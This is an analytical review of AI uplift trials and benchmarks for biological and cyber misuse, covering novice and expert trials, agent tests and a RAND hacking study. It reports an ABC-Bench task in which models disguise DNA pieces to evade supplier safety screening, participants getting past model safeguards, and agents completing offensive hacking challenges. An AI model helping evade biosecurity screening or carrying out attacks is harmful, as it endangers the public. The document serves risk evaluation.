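After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. People with AI were about 3.5 times as accurate, and the odds ratio for a correct answer was 4.16. The two measures are close when both groups' accuracy is low, but diverge as accuracy rises. If the accuracies were 40% and 80%, for example, people with AI would be twice as accurate, but the odds ratio would be 6.

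The VCT's all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect. If a question has six statements and the judgements are independent, someone who gets 61% of statements right will answer about 5% of questions correctly, and someone who gets 81% right will answer about 28%. These figures are close to the two groups' scores. An improvement of about a third on individual statements can look like a more than fivefold improvement on questions.

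### Novices with AI against experts

Four of the sets had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the VCT and 41.3% against 31.0% on the pathogen test, but 25.3% against 32.5% on the molecular biology test.

This comparison favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions while the experts had 15 to 30. The novices' lead over the experts is also uncertain, because it is roughly the size of the standard error on their score, which is about 6 percentage points for 27.7% on about 60 answers to the 60 VCT questions they worked on. The 23-point gap between novices with and without AI is much harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from only ten people.

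### Why the models did better alone

AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The models scored 49% on the molecular biology test, compared with 25% for novices with AI, and 61% on LAB-Bench, compared with 42%. Novices sometimes saw the right answer but submitted a different one.

Suppose that a novice submits the model's answer a share a of the time and their own answer otherwise, and cannot tell when the model is wrong. Then:

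score with AI = a × model's score + (1 − a) × novice's own score

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model participants used most, scores 37.6% on the full VCT. If novices score 5.1% by themselves, they would reach 27.7% by submitting the model's answer about 70% of the time. Copying every answer would raise their score to 37.6%. To score higher, they would need to do more than copy, for example by spotting the model's errors or choosing well between several models.

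The participants' comments are consistent with this account. Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices' own judgement was often an obstacle on tasks like these, and the same people could probably have done better than they did in the trial if they had trusted the models more or had more practice.

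Deferring to the AI is riskier in a laboratory, where one wrong answer can ruin weeks of work, as wrong advice about DNA pieces did in the wet-lab trial. The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they reported 100% confidence, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, was an apparent exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online, and the models had answered without the hours of research that participants could do. The gap in scores is therefore weak evidence that novices improved on the models' reasoning.

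The trial also drew attention for Zhang and colleagues' finding that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past safeguards. They used a language model to search participants' comments for signs of difficulty, and counted everyone whose comments contained none as having had little difficulty. The search found mentions of refusals from about a quarter of the participants with AI, but also from 22% of the control group, who had no AI model, so these percentages are rough.

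### Anthropic's trials, from novices to biologists

Anthropic had been running its own smaller trials since early 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the first kind, in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

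In March 2025, Anthropic reported that its model had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail. The gains were larger with Claude Opus 4 in May, and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The second kind of trial tested biologists with PhD-level expertise but no background in weapons. They had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with. Nobody carried out the protocols, but graders scored each one out of 96 points and counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

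Anthropic published the first results in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, the testing report released with the model. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, up from 1.82 times with Opus 4 and 1.32 times with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the scores as percentages. Each control score for these three models is the AI group's score divided by the ratio.

| Model | Participants | Task | Control score | AI score | Ratio |
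|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, mid-2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 57 novices | Questions, coding and design | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | PhD-level biologists | Virus protocol | 31% | 40% | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | PhD-level biologists | Virus protocol, over 2 days | 27% | 50% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 PhD-level biologists | Virus protocol, over 4 days | 34% | 67% | 1.97 |
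| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 PhD-level biologists | Virus protocol, over 3 days | 27% or 37% | 52% | 1.9 or 1.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 PhD-level biologists | Virus protocol, over 3 days | 27% or 37% | about 64% | 2.4 or 1.7 |

The last two rows share a control group of six people, so the two trials involved 28 people in all. Some accounts give 33 because they also count five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent, without a human participant. Anthropic shows the average scores from the Mythos Preview trial only in a chart, and readers disagree about the control group's average. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, gives 0.27, while another reading gives 0.37 for the control group and 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview.

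### Which rows can be compared

The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because both groups had the same task, the same control group and 16 hours of work over three days. According to Anthropic, protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group also wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but even the best protocol by any participant had two critical failures.

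Comparisons with the earlier rows are less reliable. Participants in the Opus 4 trial had two days, and those in the Opus 4.5 trial had four. Participants with Opus 4.6 had 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for those with the older Opus 4.5. The two models scored almost the same on the VCT, so the worse result may have more to do with the participants or the shorter schedule than with the model.

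The published score for Opus 4.5 also changed, from 0.668 with 5.8 critical failures to 0.61 with 5.6 in the system card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's account of the trial does not explain the difference. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would fall from 1.97 to 1.80, slightly below the ratio for Opus 4.

The average number of critical failures fell substantially, from 9.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. However, the series includes only five models, and differences in conditions alone may have shifted the average by about one failure, so it cannot show whether progress was steady or came in steps.

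The novice trial's results can't be compared directly with those of Anthropic's trials. Its participants had much less training, and most of its tasks were short questions with all-or-nothing scoring, on which people without AI scored close to zero. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, so the control groups in its trials scored about 30%. The higher ratio for novices is therefore not evidence that AI helps novices more than experts.

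Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on a more creative task. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, and those with the model scored about twice as high as the control group. Graders did not broadly consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Results with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 did not differ significantly. The ratio of about 2 is similar to the one for the virus protocols, but the two tasks test different abilities and their scores are not directly comparable.

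### How a better model can have a lower ratio

The ratio depends on the control group as much as on the model. Suppose people using one model score 0.60 and their control group scores 0.30, while people using the next model score 0.70 and a new control group scores 0.40. The second model's users score higher and the difference is still 0.30, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.75.

A control group can do better because it has more time, includes stronger people or has access to better search tools. Anthropic reports that the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial, which had four days, outscored the one in the Opus 4 trial. If it had scored the same as the earlier group, the ratio for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4 instead of 1.97. The difference shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of control group, but 2.4 would not be a fairer figure, because the people with Opus 4.5 also had the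 extra days.

The maximum score also limits the ratio. If the control group scores 0.34, even perfect protocols would give a ratio of only 2.9, and a control score of 0.50 would limit it to 2.

Small control groups also make the ratio noisy. Anthropic has not published how much individual scores varied in the Opus 4.5 trial, but if their standard deviation was 0.15, the average of the 11 people in the control group would have a standard error of about 0.045. If that average rose or fell by one standard error and the model users' score stayed the same, the ratio would move from 1.97 to 1.7 or 2.3. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is well within this range.

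Reports would avoid most of these problems if they gave both groups' scores, the difference between them and the number of critical failures. On the original figures, the difference grew from about 0.10 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.22 with Opus 4 and 0.33 with Opus 4.5, which is a clearer sign of improvement than the ratios.

### From control groups to team exercises

Anthropic dropped the virus-protocol series for its next models. To test Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, it had five teams of three plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. The uplift ratings were the participants' own, and the results include no comparison with teams working without AI.

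In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used Mythos 5, while a control group of just three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but does not give the scores.

In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with a skilled user of language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

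With so few teams, that conclusion is uncertain. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time. If specialists had a modest advantage, the result would be less likely but still possible. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team tried to do it that way.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three other teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The specialists noticed technical problems that the model had missed. The two exercises suggest that a skilled biologist with a strong model can write a plan nearly as good as a specialist's, but they cannot measure how much the model contributed.

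Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this judgement depends mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming, exercises in which experts and non-experts probed it for dangerous help. Automated tests had become less useful for this judgement as scores rose, so evidence from human participants was becoming more important, but it increasingly lacked control groups.

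### Does uplift to trained people matter more?

Trained biologists are closer to being able to cause serious harm, so a small improvement could be enough. They can ask precise questions, notice errors and carry out the laboratory work that most novices in the wet-lab trial could not complete. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's chemistry testers had also found that Mythos 5 was more useful to users with more expertise.

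Experts may have less to gain from AI models than novices. In its Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic assumed that experts could already find credible routes to catastrophic harm, and asked how much the model added. The typical expert thought it saved meaningful time, and several concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One of them cautioned that people may simply fail to notice a model's mistakes outside their own field.

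Novices are also far more numerous. A rough way to compare the groups is:

added successes = number of people × share who try × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with AI. Suppose there are 10,000 trained people and a million novices, and the same small share of each group tries. If AI raises the trained people's chance from 10% to 15% and the novices' chance from 0.01% to 0.04%, the trained people add 500 successes for every 300 that the novices add. The trained people account for more of the added risk even though their ratio p₁/p₀ is much lower (1.5 against 4). If the novices' chance rose to 0.1% instead, they would add 900 successes for every 500 that the trained people add.

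These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the calculation shows that neither side can settle the argument with a ratio from an uplift trial, because the answer depends on the absolute change in the chance of success. None of these trials measured that change for a complete project.

The trials do not establish whether novices or experts gain more from AI on a written task, because none gave both groups the same task, model and scoring. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 came close, but only its experts had a version that did not refuse requests. The best recent evidence concerns an intermediate group, biologists working outside their specialty, who wrote clearly better protocols with AI. There are many more of them than there are specialists in any one dangerous virus.

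The division between novices and experts may also matter less if they work together. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary comparing the computer-based novice trial with the wet-lab one, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would then need little manual skill, although the people running the laboratory could notice what they were making. The commentary calls for a controlled trial of the whole process, from AI-assisted design to physical result.

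## AI agents doing biology work, 2025–2026

Most uplift trials test whether models help with dangers that scientists already know about. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of SecureBio, tested whether a model could also reveal an unpublished danger. He argued that models gain this ability in stages. Esvelt had co-authored a 299-page report, due out in December 2024, on a hypothetical engineered organism that could be catastrophic if released. He ran his experiment before the report appeared, so the models could not have learned its conclusions in training.

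Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such an organism. Ten, chosen at random, could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and the other two could use only the web. Claude then graded the answers against criteria from the report. The ten with Claude averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with only two people in the control group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

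Esvelt then questioned the models himself, trying not to give away any answers. After 15 minutes, Sonnet's summary of the conversation scored 80. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored 5. He proposed four stages, defined by who can get a model to explain the danger:

- Stage 1: nobody, not even an expert who already knows about it
- Stage 2: only an expert who already knows about it
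- Stage 3: an expert who does not know about it
- Stage 4: someone without expertise

On this scale, Haiku was at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. Esvelt had no example of a model at Stage 3 or 4.

The order of the stages follows almost from their definitions, because an expert can usually get at least as much out of a model as a beginner can. Evidence for sudden steps would have to come from a series of models released over time, and Esvelt compared two models of different sizes from the same generation. Steady growth could produce the same stages. Suppose that success follows the same curve as in the example of easy and hard cyber tests, with the user's help h added to the model's ability a:

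1 / (1 + e^(d − a − h))

In a hypothetical example, the difficulty d is 6, and h is 4 for an expert who knows the danger, 2 for any other expert and 0 for a beginner. At an ability of 2, their success rates are 50%, 12% and 2%. At 4 they are 88%, 50% and 12%, and at 6 they are 98%, 88% and 50%. The three kinds of user reach 50% one after another, even though ability rises smoothly. Esvelt himself presumes that capabilities lie on a gradient, and warns that a new model could skip a stage.

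The gap between Esvelt's score with Sonnet and the participants' scores also has several possible causes. He may have given hints without meaning to, and he knew which tangents to avoid. He also kept asking the model to reconsider, while the participants largely accepted its mistaken first answers. The gap between Sonnet and Haiku is better evidence that the models differ in ability, because the same person questioned both. Esvelt proposes that experts who privately know of a threat test each new model, which does not depend on sharp stages and may give them a warning before the model can explain that threat to anyone else.

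### Agents against biologists

Esvelt's participants used a chatbot, but by then testers were also giving models tools to complete biology tasks themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three such tasks from SecureBio. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can join into a longer one. In another, it has to disguise the pieces from the safety screening that DNA suppliers use. In the third, it writes code that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. A program checks the results and gives partial credit.

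For comparison, biologists spent up to five hours on each task without AI. They had a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming in Python. The table shows average scores for the biologists and six of the eight models. The scores leave out refused requests, and an asterisk marks models that refused at least half of the requests.

| | DNA design | Avoiding screening | Robot code |
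|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | refused over 90% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | refused all | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | refused all | 73% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |

Every model beat the median expert on the tasks it attempted, but on DNA design any score above zero was enough to do so. The averages and percentiles that Liu and colleagues report are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring zero, four scoring about 75% and one scoring 100%. Several experts made programming errors, and biologists would normally do this work with dedicated design software or by hand. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have hurt the experts' performance.

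The models did worst at avoiding screening, the only task without a published method to follow. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused this task, so the table does not show how well they would have done.

SecureBio and its partners also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code, and a human assistant described the set-up, loaded the code and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in simulation, probably because it kept revising the code until it ran, whereas in simulation it did not always check its work.

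### The requirement that older models missed

In February 2026, RAND published a related test in which agents designed DNA for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the user's laboratory. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary by Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia, describes a "generational" divide among the eight models tested. Designs from GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently missed one requirement for the pieces to join correctly. Those from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro met it and reliably passed every check, including expert review.

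A few lines of code would have corrected the mistake. Such a small gap can look like a large jump. Suppose, for example, that a design has to meet four independent requirements and the older model is nearly as good as the newer one at three of them.

| | Each of three requirements | Fourth requirement | All four met | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 95% | 5% | 4% | 73% |
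| Newer model | 97% | 90% | 82% | 95% |

The share of working designs rises from 4% with the older model to 82% with the newer one, while the average pass rate across requirements rises from 73% to 95%. If a user who knew about the fourth requirement corrected the agent's errors on it every time, the older model would succeed 86% of the time and the newer one 91%. The improvement would therefore matter much more to someone who relied entirely on the agent than to someone who could spot the error.

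The example still assumes a large improvement in one skill, and RAND's test cannot show how quickly that happened. The older models came out between March and May 2025 and the newer ones between August and November, so the test includes no models from the months in between. All eight models, including the older ones, designed coherent DNA segments in some attempts, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a short listing of the RAND report. When people built one of o3's designs, for a harmless fluorescent protein, the bacteria that received it glowed green.

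Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that missed RAND's requirement, scored 96% on DNA design in ABC-Bench. That task could not have shown the same divide, because it uses a different method of joining DNA and gives partial credit.

Both tests also leave out some of the planning a whole project needs. RAND chose the plasmids in advance, and ABC-Bench specifies the target sequence. High scores on these narrower tasks are therefore compatible with UK AISI's December 2025 finding that agents still struggled to design a whole plasmid.

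### GPT-5 improves a laboratory method

In the same month, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) described an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to improve a common method for copying DNA in bacteria. The model proposed changes, scientists at the start-up Red Queen Bio tested them in the lab, and the results went into the model's next prompt. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave the model no other guidance.

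The method yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA after five rounds and 44 variants of the joining step, plus 13 variants of the step that puts DNA into bacteria. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how people handled the bacteria, which alone improved the yield 36-fold. The more original idea, a combination of two proteins that OpenAI had not seen in any existing laboratory method, improved it 2.6-fold.

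The scientists measured each variant only once in the initial search, so some could have ranked highly by chance. Many of the leading variants showed smaller gains when OpenAI retested them, but the final choices still showed improvements in three repeat experiments. The study had no comparison group of biologists given the same number of attempts, so it shows that GPT-5 could find a useful change but not that it was better than a person. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes.

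A robot that carried out part of the work reproduced 89% of the relative improvement that people obtained with an earlier variant, but with about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI later connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to try to improve production of one protein. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that people still had to oversee the procedures and handle materials. When the team tried 12 other proteins, a common test detected only six of them. In one run, a unit-conversion error left a whole plate without protein.

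### Agents still misjudge evidence

*BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents interpret laboratory data, using 111 problems from published datasets, such as whether a mutation helps a virus escape antibodies. It compared 22 configurations, each a model combined with the software that gives it tools. They solved between 25.4% and 50.3% of the problems they attempted, with an average of 37.6%, and Claude Opus 5 did best.

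Scores varied widely by subject. Agents solved 65% of the problems on how easily a pathogen spreads and 28% of those on how much harm it does. They did better with laboratory measurements (43%) than with protein structures or sequences (24% each).

On one problem, the measurements of an antibody conflicted, and the right answer was to wait for another experiment. Opus 5 rejected the antibody in all eight of its attempts, though it often named the missing experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the lowest overall score, chose to wait in five of its six attempts. On another problem, Opus 5 accounted for the uncertainty in each measurement and succeeded every time, while GPT-5.5 applied one fixed cutoff and failed every time.

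Wang and colleagues built the benchmark around mistakes they had seen agents make, so the problems are deliberately hard. These scores therefore do not mean that agents would get half or more of such work wrong. The researchers compared models with each other, not with biologists. If refusals count as failures, Opus 5 falls to 42.3% and xAI's Grok 4.6 takes first place with 44.1%.

RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when agents had to apply what they knew. Many of the seven models scored about 80% when asked to name a suitable computer tool for a given function, such as designing a protein, but all seven scored lower when the question described a realistic project. Agents could also run two of these tools, but most did not succeed every time, often because they mishandled data. More biological detail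 in the instructions did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might not know what information an agent needs.

SecureBio reached much the same conclusion from its own protein design test. The agents used the tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a multi-step workflow.

### Inventing new threats

OpenAI has begun to test its models on more open-ended research. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates tests for the "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability from additional assessments run for information. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identifies several exploratory tests that were new to him.

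Bio-Probe tests how well a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model cannot have memorized them, but the small sample makes the scores imprecise. EUREKA-Bench tests how well a model develops new prediction methods in computational biology, and scores the methods' accuracy and novelty separately.

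The company Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could complete with no guidance after the start. The project would take weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to modify three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new biological threats using a version of Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because they could be dangerous, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

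This was close to a test for Stage 4 on Esvelt's scale. A model could fail it and still help an expert who asked more precise questions. The verdict is also consistent with GPT-5's original idea in the laboratory, because GPT-5 had a defined goal and could learn from several rounds of results, while the pandemic experts gave Astra neither.

### Uneven gains

Agents perform at or near expert level on well-specified computer tasks with documented methods, especially when they can run their work and see the errors. They are less reliable when they have to weigh conflicting evidence or plan a long project. The two pandemic experts also found Astra weak at inventing threats. In most of these tests, people are still needed for the physical work.

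The same model can score very differently on different tests. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a test of complete investigations of biological data, Opus 5 scored 79%, but it scored 50% at best on BioSecBench-Function. By November, the eight leading models on the Vals AI test all scored between about 75% and 81%, and Opus 5.5 had the same score as Opus 5. An average across such different tests would depend mostly on which tests it included.

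SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found "mixed changes" from earlier models and no distinct jump. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt biological AI tools from scientific papers and achieved 78% to 107% of their published performance. On a more advanced version of the screening task, it scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on written tests rose in virology but fell in molecular biology and on highly specialized questions.

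## The RAND cyber trial: chatbots in 2025, agents in 2026

Meta's 2024 trial with Llama 3 found no clear benefit for people who used the model to hack, but in 2025 models working alone completed their first expert-level hacking task. UK AISI commissioned RAND to test whether stronger models would help people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomized trial, which had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

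RAND wanted to study attackers below expert level, so the participants were novices and more technical people, some with a background in security. Half of them could use AI models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots, so a model could suggest a command but the participant had to run it. The tasks formed three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system.

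### Who finished the chains

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher than in the control group for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues report that their uplift estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

An 18-point gain could easily be chance in a trial of this size. If each tier had 39 people with AI and 39 without, and 30% of novices finished without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the 5-point gain for technical people would be even less certain, with an interval from roughly −17 to 43 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the result "limited evidence" that novices gained more, and note that other studies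 have found that AI narrows skill differences.

The result on the harder chains is more informative. If 78 people with AI had tried a chain and one had finished, the upper end of the interval around the completion rate would be only about 7%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people like the participants to complete these attacks, although the chatbots may have helped with parts of them.

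For novices, uplift was largest on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that the models gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without making them better at every later step. Such help can raise the completion rate noticeably on an easy chain but very little on a hard one. Suppose AI raises the share of people who pass the first question from 50% to 75% and changes nothing else. If three more questions follow and people pass each one 80% of the time, the completion rate rises from 26% to 38%. If they pass each one only 20% of the time, it rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect.

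Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some slower people finish, their times raise the AI group's average and make the models look less useful. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by including people who never succeeded.

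Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help people get from models with safeguards, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have got further.

### The same challenges with an agent

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up with a very different result. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

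The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. However, no novices took part in this test, and several other things had changed since the trial.

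| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five models released by August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Product | Chatbot | Agent |
| User | Novices and technical participants | RAND researchers |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison | Control group without AI | Participants in the earlier trial |
| Result | Share of people who finished | Whether the agent finished |

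The first three rows alone allow eight combinations of older or newer model, chatbot or agent, and participant or researcher. RAND tested two that differ in all three respects, so its results cannot show which change mattered most. Other studies have varied one or two of these factors at a time.

### How much came from newer models

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran the same agent, OpenAI's Codex, with different models on 104 web-hacking challenges. Codex solved an average of 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The failure rate fell by three-quarters from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later.

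The newer models also had larger budgets, up to $5 per challenge for GPT-5.5 compared with $0.75 for GPT-5. The extra money explains only a small part of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges (86%) for $0.75 or less. The challenges were public, so the newer models' training data may include more about them, although Dhakal and colleagues changed the hidden answers.

Newer models clearly helped, but GPT-5, one of the models in RAND's trial, already solved 67% of these challenges as an agent without human guidance. The challenges differ from RAND's, so this result does not predict how GPT-5 would have done on the attack chains, but it suggests that the participants' poor results understate what the models of 2025 could do.

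Steady progress would also have made some difference. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Opus 4.6 came out six months after Opus 4.1, so at that rate the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4. If the harder chains were slightly too long for Opus 4.1, that growth could have been enough for Opus 4.6 to complete them.

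### How much came from using an agent

The closest comparison of chatbots and agents comes from a 24-hour hacking competition at a university. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 participants a chat assistant that used three Claude models to help with 17 new challenges. They also ran the same models on those challenges as agents, without human help. The best agent would have finished second.

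This may be because participants mostly carried messages between the model and the computer, which an agent can do itself. In the chat logs, they often pasted in a whole challenge, asked the model to solve it, and ran whatever it suggested. They typically replied with a command's output within 23 seconds of receiving the command, and they reviewed and rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. Participants with little experience using AI succeeded at 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 62% for those with more experience.

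Inexperienced AI users also accounted for 91% of the refusals and similar safeguard errors, partly because they phrased harmless requests in ways that sounded harmful. The agents did not have this problem. Similar phrasing may explain some of the refusals RAND's participants received.

Results still varied greatly between agents. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each one solved within three attempts.

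| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With Sonnet 4.5, the best agent solved four times as many challenges as the worst. With the much weaker Haiku 3.5, three of the four agents had the same score. A good agent therefore helps more with a strong model. Opus 4.1, which was in RAND's trial, solved nearly half of the challenges when run in Claude Code, although having three attempts gave it an advantage.

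Extra tries matter even more in a long attack than in a single task, so an agent can turn failure into success without any improvement in the model. If an attack has n steps and allows r independent tries at each, with a probability p of success per try, the chance of completing it is:

[1 − (1 − p)ʳ]ⁿ

For an attack with ten steps, this gives:

| Tries per step | Older model (p = 75%) | Newer model (p = 90%) |
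|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 35% |
| 2 | 52% | 90% |
| 3 | 85% | 99% |

A person with a chatbot can also retry, but has to run each command, copy back the error and keep going when nothing works. An agent does this in seconds. Retrying helps less in practice because attempts are not independent. Tang and colleagues saw agents repeat the same wrong approach until their budget ran out.

The table also shows that the share of the change that came from the agent depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Moving from one try with the older model to two tries with the newer one raises the success rate by 84 points. The extra try accounts for 46 of those points if it is counted first and 55 if it is counted second, which leaves 38 or 29 for the newer model.

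*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment to isolate the effect of the product in a task outside security. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately. Existing skill predicted accuracy only for students with the chatbot. The difference between the two groups is probably larger than it would be with ordinary products, because the chatbot could not see the students' code and gave only short, generic examples.

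### Would a novice get the same result?

The RAND researchers avoided giving Claude Code any hacking advice, and results from Dhakal and colleagues suggest such advice is unnecessary. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each of two rounds with its standard instructions, and between 58 and 68 with added security instructions. But unlike novices, the RAND researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, could tell when a process had stopped responding, and did not have to choose a target.

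The ability to choose what to attack may matter more outside a test than in one. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* describes tests of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as agents on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. The agents did very well on directed tasks but less well on a broader, more realistic assignment. RAND's challenges were closer to directed tasks, since each gave the agent a system known to be vulnerable.

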